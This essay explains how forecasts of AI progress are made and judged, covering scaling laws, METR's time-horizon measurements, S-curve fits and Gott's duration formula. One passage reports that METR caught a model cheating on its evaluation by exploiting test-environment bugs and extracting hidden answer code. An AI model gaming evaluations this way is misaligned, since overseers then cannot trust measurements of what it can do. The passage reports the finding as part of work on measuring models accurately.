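# Will progress in neural-network AI continue? How to make and judge the arguments on each side

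## What is being forecast, and which claims get confused

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Almost all the systems in question today are neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They have improved steadily for years. People have long argued, often bitterly, about whether that record justifies expecting similar progress in the future. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same sentence to make different claims.

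### The basic terms

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, a formula measures how far its output is from the right one, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct.

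Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. A language model needs roughly six operations per weight per fragment of text, so a network with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods, so that the same performance takes less compute. If a new method needs a third of the operations, a developer can use a third of the compute for the same performance, or use the original amount and get the performance that would have taken three times as much with the old method.

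A scaling law connects these quantities to results. It is a formula, which researchers fit to a series of training runs, for predicting a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. With compute alone, a simple version is

error = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and E, k and a are constants that come out of the fit. E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. If a were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the error above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left. The error in question is error at predicting text. Nothing in the formula refers to jobs or skills.

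Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to measure what models can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. This means that the best models get nearly everything right, leaving almost no room for scores to rise.

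Two measures are meant to last longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon; its 80% horizon is shorter. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. If the horizon grows exponentially, it doubles over a constant period, called its doubling time. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks, adjusting for their difficulty. ECI points have meaning only within the index, so a ten-point gain does not mean that a model is ten per cent smarter.

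### Three moves

Some people argue that AI will keep improving because it has been improving. The essayist Scott Alexander defends a careful version of this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He grants that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. But the curve need not start to level off just when someone happens to look at it. He therefore argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level must either give a model of the process or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

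Others refuse to forecast from a record alone. In *A new way to explain explanation*, a talk about science in general, not AI, the physicist David Deutsch (2009) complained of people who promise that a statistical trend will continue but give no "hard-to-vary" account of its cause. In his view, they might as well say that "a wizard did it". An account is hard to vary if nobody can change its details and still explain the same facts. For AI, it would have to state what produces the gains (chips, money, data, better methods) specifically enough that we could tell what would end them. Alexander also thinks that the best way to predict a trend is to understand fully the process behind it. The main disagreement is over what to do when nobody does.

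Other people argue from what has not happened. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complains in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that for a quarter of a century he has heard researchers promise a solution "next year with a little bit more data". A reader in the MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The most extreme form of this argument is that because it has not happened, it never will. Marcus does not go that far, but disputes the belief that more data and more compute will be enough.

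### Five claims that share the word "progress"

A milestone is a named capability with a stated test, such as completing a month-long software project unaided. People use the word "progress" for at least five different claims about this one milestone.

1. The inputs keep growing: companies buy more training compute every year, and researchers keep improving the methods.
2. A measured score keeps rising.
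3. Some AI system completes the project by the end of 2028.
4. A language model of the present kind, larger and more refined, completes it.
5. Some AI system completes it eventually, by whatever method.

Even if spending on compute doubles every year through 2028, benchmark scores could stall if developers run short of useful training data. Even if the best model goes from 60% to 95% on a coding benchmark, every model could still fail at the month-long project, because the benchmark's tasks take an afternoon and a program can grade them, while the project involves four weeks of changing requirements and other people's code. If a system does complete the project in 2028, but is built on a design that is obscure today, the claim about the date is true and the claim about the present method is false. The reverse is true if language models first complete it in 2033.

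The claim about "eventually" is true if a system meets the 2028 date or if a language model ever does the job. It can also be true if neither happens, for example because an unknown design succeeds in 2060. So it is very hard to refute, and of little help to anyone who has to plan for 2028.

Inferring a milestone from a benchmark score causes the most confusion in published arguments. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that language models do well on benchmarks and have even solved some open problems in mathematics, but deny that any of this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean robust, flexible competence across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

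AGI is the milestone people argue about most, and its definitions vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this definition among others and argues that they mostly suit the people who offer them. Whatever the motives, differing definitions make claims about AGI hard to compare. R&D World reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put himself at "70 to 80% there", while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that AGI had already arrived. Huang meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

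Wording alone can move a forecast by decades, so a date is of little use without a definition of what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues report a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Yudkowsky discusses an earlier survey of 352 researchers in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Those researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming humans within 44 years when asked about "every task", and within 121 years when asked about all occupations. He took this as a sign that they had no real estimate to give. Commenters under the essay offered the milder explanation that people asked about occupations had first worked through a series of particular jobs, and may have felt bound to put "all of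 them" later than each.

### Four ways of saying no

Claims that progress won't continue need to be sorted in the same way. "Progress will slow", "progress will stop", "this method won't get there" and "it can't be done" are different forecasts, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Slower growth can delay a milestone without preventing it. If a time horizon of 16 hours doubles every four months, it reaches 160 hours, about a working month, in a little over 13 months. If it doubles every eight months, that takes nearly 27 months. A sceptic who predicted a slowdown would be right in the second case, but the milestone would still be reached.

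A stop is a bigger claim, though it may be temporary. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the field, on the "clear possibility" that researchers will hit some difficulty and not find a solution quickly. In the same interview, Bengio called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought continued advance more likely, so he was less pessimistic than the headline suggests.

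"Not by this route" is probably the denial that readers most often mistake for something stronger. Morrison (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as seeing "absolutely no way" that autoregressive LLMs, models that produce text one fragment at a time, will reach human intelligence. But Landymore reports that LeCun believes a different kind of model, trained on physical data as well as language, is the way to truly advanced AI. A writer at Resilience writes that "AGI will happen never", but the sentence begins by limiting the claim to current approaches based on language models.

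A claim that something is impossible has to hold for every method, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs an argument that names a barrier, and confidence alone is not enough. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, keeps these denials apart better than most. Bouchard argues that scaling up language models will not produce AGI, that some other approach eventually will, and that the chance of AGI by 2032 is below 0.1%. Getting from the first claim to the third requires a further premise, that no new approach could go from conception to working AGI within seven years. Bouchard states this premise openly, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes attacked it in a reply. Byrnes pointed out that in 2018 today's language models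 amounted to a paper or two, and the best AI could not pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later, language models were solving unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bouchard answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI, and that a lot of progress may not be enough. That is fair, and Byrnes's example cannot show that the next approach would reach AGI, but it does make a probability below 0.1% hard to defend.

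### What "reliably" could mean

People who expect progress to continue often call it reliable. This can mean that the trend has held in most years or that the forecast deserves high confidence, and one can easily be true without the other.

If a trend has held in nine years out of ten, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it holds for the next five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For ten years it is 35%. So even a trend with an excellent record can support a five-year forecast that is little better than a coin toss. Conversely, a forecast with a low enough bar can be nearly certain even when gains are very uneven from year to year. For example, the best score so far on a fixed benchmark can't go down, so a forecast that the record will not fall is certain but uninformative.

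Alexander's default calculation gives a 22% chance that the trend in AI will last less than another two years, so he does not claim reliability in the sense of high confidence.

### Writing a forecast that can fail

"AI will keep improving" is hardly a forecast, because any gain by any model on any test makes it true. Some early predictions about AI were easier to check. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* recalls that the computer scientist Herbert Simon promised machines capable of "any work that a man can do" by 1985, and in 1985 everyone could see that he was wrong. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. His prediction is much harder to prove wrong, because people can disagree about what "substantially" and "generation" mean.

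A usable forecast needs a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge. Here is the vague sentence again with all four:

*By 31 December 2028, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for at least one AI model.*

The measure is the time horizon, the threshold is a working month, and METR is the judge. The forecaster then attaches a probability. Someone also has to decide beforehand how to resolve the forecast if METR stops publishing or has no tasks long enough to measure such a horizon. The second is a serious possibility because benchmarks saturate quickly. The simplest rule is to resolve the forecast as "no" if METR hasn't published a figure, but then the forecast depends partly on whether METR publishes one, and the probability should reflect that.

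A model with a 50% time horizon of 160 hours may still be unable to complete month-long projects reliably on its own, because it fails half of the test tasks of that length, and those tasks are tidier than most paid work. A forecaster interested in real projects could have three named engineers choose ten in advance, and count the forecast as correct only if the engineers accept the finished software for at least eight. This test takes more work to judge, but it is closer to what people want to know.

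Leaving out one element can make a bold prediction hard to judge. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Bouchard calls this prediction "dead wrong". As Bouchard reports it, the prediction includes a number and a deadline but not whose code counts, and the share at one AI company could be very different from the share worldwide.

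Precision will not make everyone agree. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are at bottom philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, and that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. But two people with opposed philosophies can put different probabilities on the claim about METR, and at the end of 2028 we can check whose forecast was better.

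### Yudkowsky's question

Most claims that AI will not be able to do something come with a distant date or none. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes a way to get a prediction that can be tested sooner. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers were mostly agreeing that AGI was very far off, he asked them from the audience to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident AI could not manage in the next two years.

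After a silence, two panellists offered answers, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. AI systems were then getting 50 to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. A new result reached as much as 70% within months, but the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, with a year left.

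He reasons that the near future is easier to predict than the far future. Someone whose model of the field rules out a capability for the next ten years should be able to readily name many lesser capabilities that it rules out for the next two. If they can't, he suspects that their confidence isn't based on a model at all.

I think that suspicion is only partly justified. Asking for the "least impressive" feat makes the question harder, because it requires knowing the exact limit of what is possible, and a person can be sure that some feats are far out of reach without knowing that limit. Silence in front of an audience may also be ordinary caution. But a sceptic who has an argument, and not just a mood, should be able to name *some* feat beyond the supposed barrier. For example, a sceptic who says language models cannot learn a new skill from a handful of examples should be able to name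 a job that requires this and predict that the models will still fail at it on a given date.

One commenter on the essay suggested regularly surveying machine-learning researchers on the question, so that people could check the answers later. It would also be worth asking optimists for the most impressive thing they are very confident AI *will* do within two years.

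## Fitting the trend, and why the data do not show where it bends

A forecast that METR will report a 160-hour time horizon by the end of 2028 depends on a growth rate. METR estimates this rate by fitting curves twice, first to each model's test results and then to the horizons of successive models. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement about the result comes from choices made before the fitting and from what people assume about the curve after the last data point.

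### From test results to a doubling time

To get a task's length, t, METR in most cases pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its current figures. An AI model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write as

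p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

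The second fit uses only models that were at the frontier when they came out. It is a straight line through the logarithms of their horizons:

log h = β₀ + β₁ × d

where d is the release date. A straight line in log h is an exponential in h, and with natural logarithms the doubling time is 0.693 / β₁. In March 2025 METR also tried a straight line in h itself and a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better than either. Ge and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 for METR's line, meaning that release date accounts for 98% of the variation in log h. That is impressive, but an S-curve that had not yet begun to bend would produce points that fit a straight line just as well.

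### One model, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its suite with 228 tasks instead of 170. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. METR gave three doubling times, which differ only because their trend lines start at different dates. For each one, the projected horizon a year later is 320 × 2^(365/d) minutes, where d is the doubling time in days.

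| Line starts in | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

All three lines reach 160 hours before the end of 2028, so the choice of window matters less for that forecast than for one about June 2027, where it decides the answer. The lines also move further apart over time, and by October 2028 they are at about 220, 1,400 and 20,000 hours.

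If horizons had grown along a single exponential, every time window would give roughly the same doubling time. The doubling times differ, so either growth sped up or the horizon scale is uneven, and there is evidence that the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

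The models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so the window used to estimate the 89-day doubling time includes most of that easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Opus 4.5 lie beyond that stretch, and between them the horizon doubled about every 113 days. An estimate from two points is weak, but it suggests that 89 days is on the fast side.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend, even when the models are the same. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, mainly because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new suite better overall.

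### What METR has measured since

The first big test came in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That estimate is above all three lines, but each line passes through the interval. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

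On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that this lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 17%, from about 14.5 hours to 12, and that METR's doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days (interval 104 to 158). If the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by the same proportion, the one-year figures in the table become roughly 16, 31 and 77 hours.

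METR's task suite then had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. In June METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment, in one case extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

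On 20 November 2026, METR published a longer task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite adds tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

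OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. By then the three lines had reached about 14, 24 and 49 hours. Press reports put Astra at "about a work week", or 40 hours, which is far above the first line and somewhat below the last. That figure is rounded and comes from a different suite than the 320 minutes, so it can't settle which window was best. It does count against the 2019 line, which was fitted to the longest record.

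In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at 110 days each would move the date of a milestone by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but he could not test this.

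### Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

None of these measurements bears much on where growth will stop. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, is

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − d₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and d₀ the inflection point, at which h equals K/2. Long before d₀ the exponential term in the denominator is enormous and the 1 hardly counts. What remains is h ≈ K × e^(r(d − d₀)), an ordinary exponential.

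In that approximation, K and d₀ cannot be estimated separately. If the ceiling doubles and the inflection point moves one doubling time later, the early curve stays the same. Infinitely many pairs of ceiling and inflection date therefore fit early data about equally well, and small errors in the data points determine which pair a logistic fit returns. METR makes the same objection on its tracker page, where it warns of "wildly different asymptotes". Anders Sandberg and colleagues wrote about the problem in *Sigmoids Behaving Badly* (2021).

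The S-curve falls below the exponential it started as by the fraction h/K, where h is the current horizon and K is the ceiling. A model with a 40-hour horizon is therefore 4% below the exponential if the ceiling is 1,000 hours, and 0.4% below if it is 10,000 hours. No one can tell 4% from 0.4% with measurements whose intervals run from 5 to 66 hours. Even at the inflection point, the shortfall is only a factor of two, which is about the size of METR's uncertainty over Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes).

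A bend would be visible sooner in several successive models than in a single one, because the doubling time gets longer as the curve approaches its ceiling. But the lengthening also comes late, and at a quarter of the ceiling the doubling time has grown by only a third. A curve that began by doubling every 110 days would then reach its inflection point in under six months.

METR also says that a logistic is "a poor fit" because growth shows no sign of slowing. This is slightly too strong, because a logistic with a distant ceiling fits as well as the exponential. The lack of slowing is evidence only against ceilings close to current levels.

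### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted such a curve to METR's old-suite figures for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025). Their curve's inflection point was already past, on 6 June 2025, although METR had said that an S-curve would put it far in the future.

They also fitted a more elaborate model, which treats a system's horizon as the ability of the base network multiplied by "reasoning", the gain from training a network to work through intermediate steps before it answers. They tried an S-curve, an exponential, and a spline (a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces) for the growth of each part. Their table gives the mean squared error of every fit, and the last column gives its square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

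| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve fits best by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence. Ge and colleagues measured the error on the same 15 points they had used to fit the curves. This favors more flexible curves whether or not they can predict anything, and the S-curve has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two.

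They also calculated the errors from raw horizons rather than their logarithms, so the newest models dominate the total. A curve that predicts 150 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated at 173, is off by 13% and adds 529 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that predicts twice the true 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 adds only 29. METR's line was not fitted to minimize this sum, because its fit counts an error of a factor of two equally at every horizon length.

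The last row of the table shows that the comparison has little to do with the shape of the curve. The two-part exponential becomes a single exponential if the contribution of reasoning shrinks to zero, so it could have matched METR's 339.93 almost exactly. It scored more than eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to a different target, the success or failure of individual attempts.

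They say much of this themselves. They call the comparison unfair, consider continued exponential growth plausible, and present their method as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

A logistic's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Their curve had its inflection point in mid-2025, when the frontier stood at about 100 minutes on the old suite (94 for OpenAI's o3 in April, 109 for Grok 4 in July), so the fitted ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their sample, measured 289 minutes on the same suite, a figure METR had published seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the curve.

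Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence against the paper's ceiling. Its 12-hour horizon was measured on the new suite, which gives some models longer horizons. But even if the ceiling were raised by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon grew with the change of suite, it would be only about five hours. A work week is nearly eight times that. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who saw a sigmoid too early.

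The later models rule out this particular curve, with its ceiling of a few hours, but not S-curves in general. For example, an S-curve could start out doubling every 110 days, pass through 40 hours in September 2026 and have a ceiling of 2,000 hours. This curve fits the recent record about as well as an exponential does. It would reach 160 hours in April 2027, only ten days later than the exponential, and its inflection point would fall in May 2028.

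### Stacked S-curves

The more interesting part of the paper is a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply one another, each following its own S-curve. In simplified form, progress at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

with k technologies whose inflection points lie α apart, where α is at least 2. Well before its own inflection point, each factor grows like eˣ. At the start all k of them do, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each factor that passes its inflection point flattens out and stops contributing. Ge and colleagues prove that once the last one has done so, f stays between one quarter and 1, which is its ceiling.

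They summarise this as exponential progress until the final inflection point, with a base that shrinks over time. With three well-separated technologies, the growth rate drops from 3 to 2 to 1 to zero, and the doubling time lengthens from 0.23 to 0.35 to 0.69 units of time before growth ends. In METR's windows, however, doubling times get shorter. A fixed stack of curves that were all rising from the start could not produce that pattern, but it could occur if new curves were added to the stack.

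Reasoning enters their fitted model in this way:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for any model without reasoning training, so it has no effect before the first model with it, OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024. For models with that training, it multiplies base ability. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so the models that contradicted the single S-curve in the spring could not yet test this forecast.

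Extending the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the autumn's models, at METR's old seven-month doubling time gives a little over six hours for July 2026. Reasoning would then have been about halfway to its ceiling and could at most roughly double the total, to perhaps 13 hours. A work week is about three times that. The calculation is rough and mixes two task suites, but those flaws probably don't account for a gap that large.

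A defender could reply that a new method arrived and added another curve to the stack. Ge and colleagues allow for this, saying that progress will plateau unless significant breakthroughs happen, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will. But the idea then fits any outcome, because a defender can explain a halt in growth by saying the last curve has bent, and continued growth by saying there was another curve. It becomes a forecast only if someone says beforehand what would count as a new component and by what date growth must slow without one.

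Their argument does reveal an assumption behind METR's line. The record since 2019 already includes the arrival of reasoning, so anyone who extends the line assumes that similarly important methods will keep appearing about as often, or that the present ones can still improve results a lot. The points on the chart cannot show whether either is true.

### A scale built from many benchmarks

METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, so a second trend from other material is a useful check. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

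score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks share models, the fit can place all of them on one scale, even though no model took every test. Zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units.

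Each benchmark saturates, but the combined scale has no built-in maximum. The frontier rose in a straight line on this scale, at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The method does not force this result, because the fit uses neither release dates nor training compute.

Ho and colleagues extend the line to October 2028 and get a capability of about 4.4. To say what that means, they relate capability to METR's horizons by the formula

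horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which has an R² of 0.85. They arrive at a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30.

The projection of 17 weeks uses 168-hour weeks, so readers who take it to mean four months of someone's job will underestimate it by a factor of four. Three years at the slow end of the growth rate take GPT-5's 2.65 to 4.00, which the formula converts to about 440 hours. The fast end gives 4.66, or about 5,000 hours. These match the interval's 2.6 and 30 weeks only if a week has 168 hours, but METR's horizons count the hours a person works. In 40-hour weeks, the projection is about 71 weeks, with an interval from 11 to 126.

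The projection is also very sensitive to capability, since a difference of 0.1 changes the horizon by 45%. And the formula has to hold far beyond the models Ho and colleagues used to fit it. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Still, even the lower end of their interval is well above 160 hours.

Newer readings of the index show no downward bend either. On OpenAI's internal version, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch's, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. METR found a sharper change in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of the index, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8,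 according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

That upward bend depends on which models are included in the fit, much as METR's doubling time depends on the time window. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that if the fit includes only public models, one can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for acceleration depends on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

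## How long a trend should be expected to last when its cause is unknown

The measurements can't show where growth will level off, so any estimate of how much longer the trend will last needs some other basis. People disagree about whether there is one when nobody knows what causes the trend.

### Alexander's default

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives examples of trends that people could forecast from their causes. Someone can forecast an epidemic if they know how quickly the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it. Airspeed records are harder to forecast, but he thinks a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and a smart economist could have worked out that no country had reason to pay for whatever came next.

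AI forecasters understand only some of the causes of AI progress. They understand data centres and what they cost, but they are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data, and they don't know why scaling laws work or whether they might stop working. Alexander therefore expects sceptics who claim to understand the process to give figures for data-centre growth and algorithmic progress, and to explain where earlier models went wrong. Those who treat AI as a black box should use Lindy's law as their default.

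He illustrates the default with a geyser. A walker who knows nothing else about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted 100,000 years ago. The walker shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, because that would mean arriving at the very end of a very long cycle. If the sign gives ten minutes instead, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. In both cases, the walker's estimate of the wait depends only on the time since the last eruption.

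### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave this reasoning a precise form in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is not special, and Gott applied it to time. Suppose a trend is t years old and will last T years altogether. If the observer has arrived at a random moment, the fraction of its life already over, t/T, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years when T is at least t + s, or in other words when t/T is no more than t/(t + s). Therefore

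P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

The probability is one half when s equals t, so the median remaining life is the trend's present age. Leaving out 2.5% at each end gives a 95% interval for the remaining life, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports how the formula's predictions turned out. Of the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway the day his original paper came out, 40 had since closed, all within the predicted interval. The predictions for 312 of the 313 world leaders in power that day had also been settled, and 295 of those 312 (94.55%) were right.

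This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the top of the interval is about 1,500 times the bottom. For a seven-year-old trend, the interval runs from nine weeks to 273 years. Gott's successes therefore provide little evidence about the chance that AI progress will continue for another two years, which Alexander uses the formula to calculate.

### What the formula assumes about lifetimes

The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), thinks Gott's random-moment argument applies to an observer who doesn't yet know a thing's age, whereas people ask about things whose age they know. He accepts that a random dog has an even chance of being in the first half of its life, but a dog known to be 14 does not have an even chance of reaching 28.

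Caves had tried to get Gott to bet on this. In December 1999 he listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten. For each one he offered to bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula implied an expected gain of $3,000 for him from the six bets, but he declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won $6,000. Gott replies that the formula works for a random dog but not for dogs chosen because they are old. That is a fair defence, but it rules out many of the predictions that made the formula famous, because Gott applied it to particular things whose ages he knew, including the Berlin Wall and the journal *Nature*.

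The chance that something of known age will last longer depends on how many things of its kind survive to each age. If S(t) is the share that last at least t years, then something that has already lasted t years has a chance of S(t + s)/S(t) of lasting another s years. Caves shows that this matches Gott's formula if the probability of a total lifetime T falls off as 1/T². Then S(t) is proportional to 1/t, and the ratio is t/(t + s).

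Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. Alexander says he is assuming one but admits he doesn't know what it means for AI. One sensible interpretation is that the trend has the same chance of ending every year, but we don't know that chance and treat every possible rate as equally likely. Averaging over the rates gives Gott's formula exactly. Each year the trend survives makes the high rates less likely, so an older trend gets a longer forecast.

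If each further year of progress costs several times as much as the last, the trend may become more likely to stop as it ages, just as a dog becomes more likely to die.

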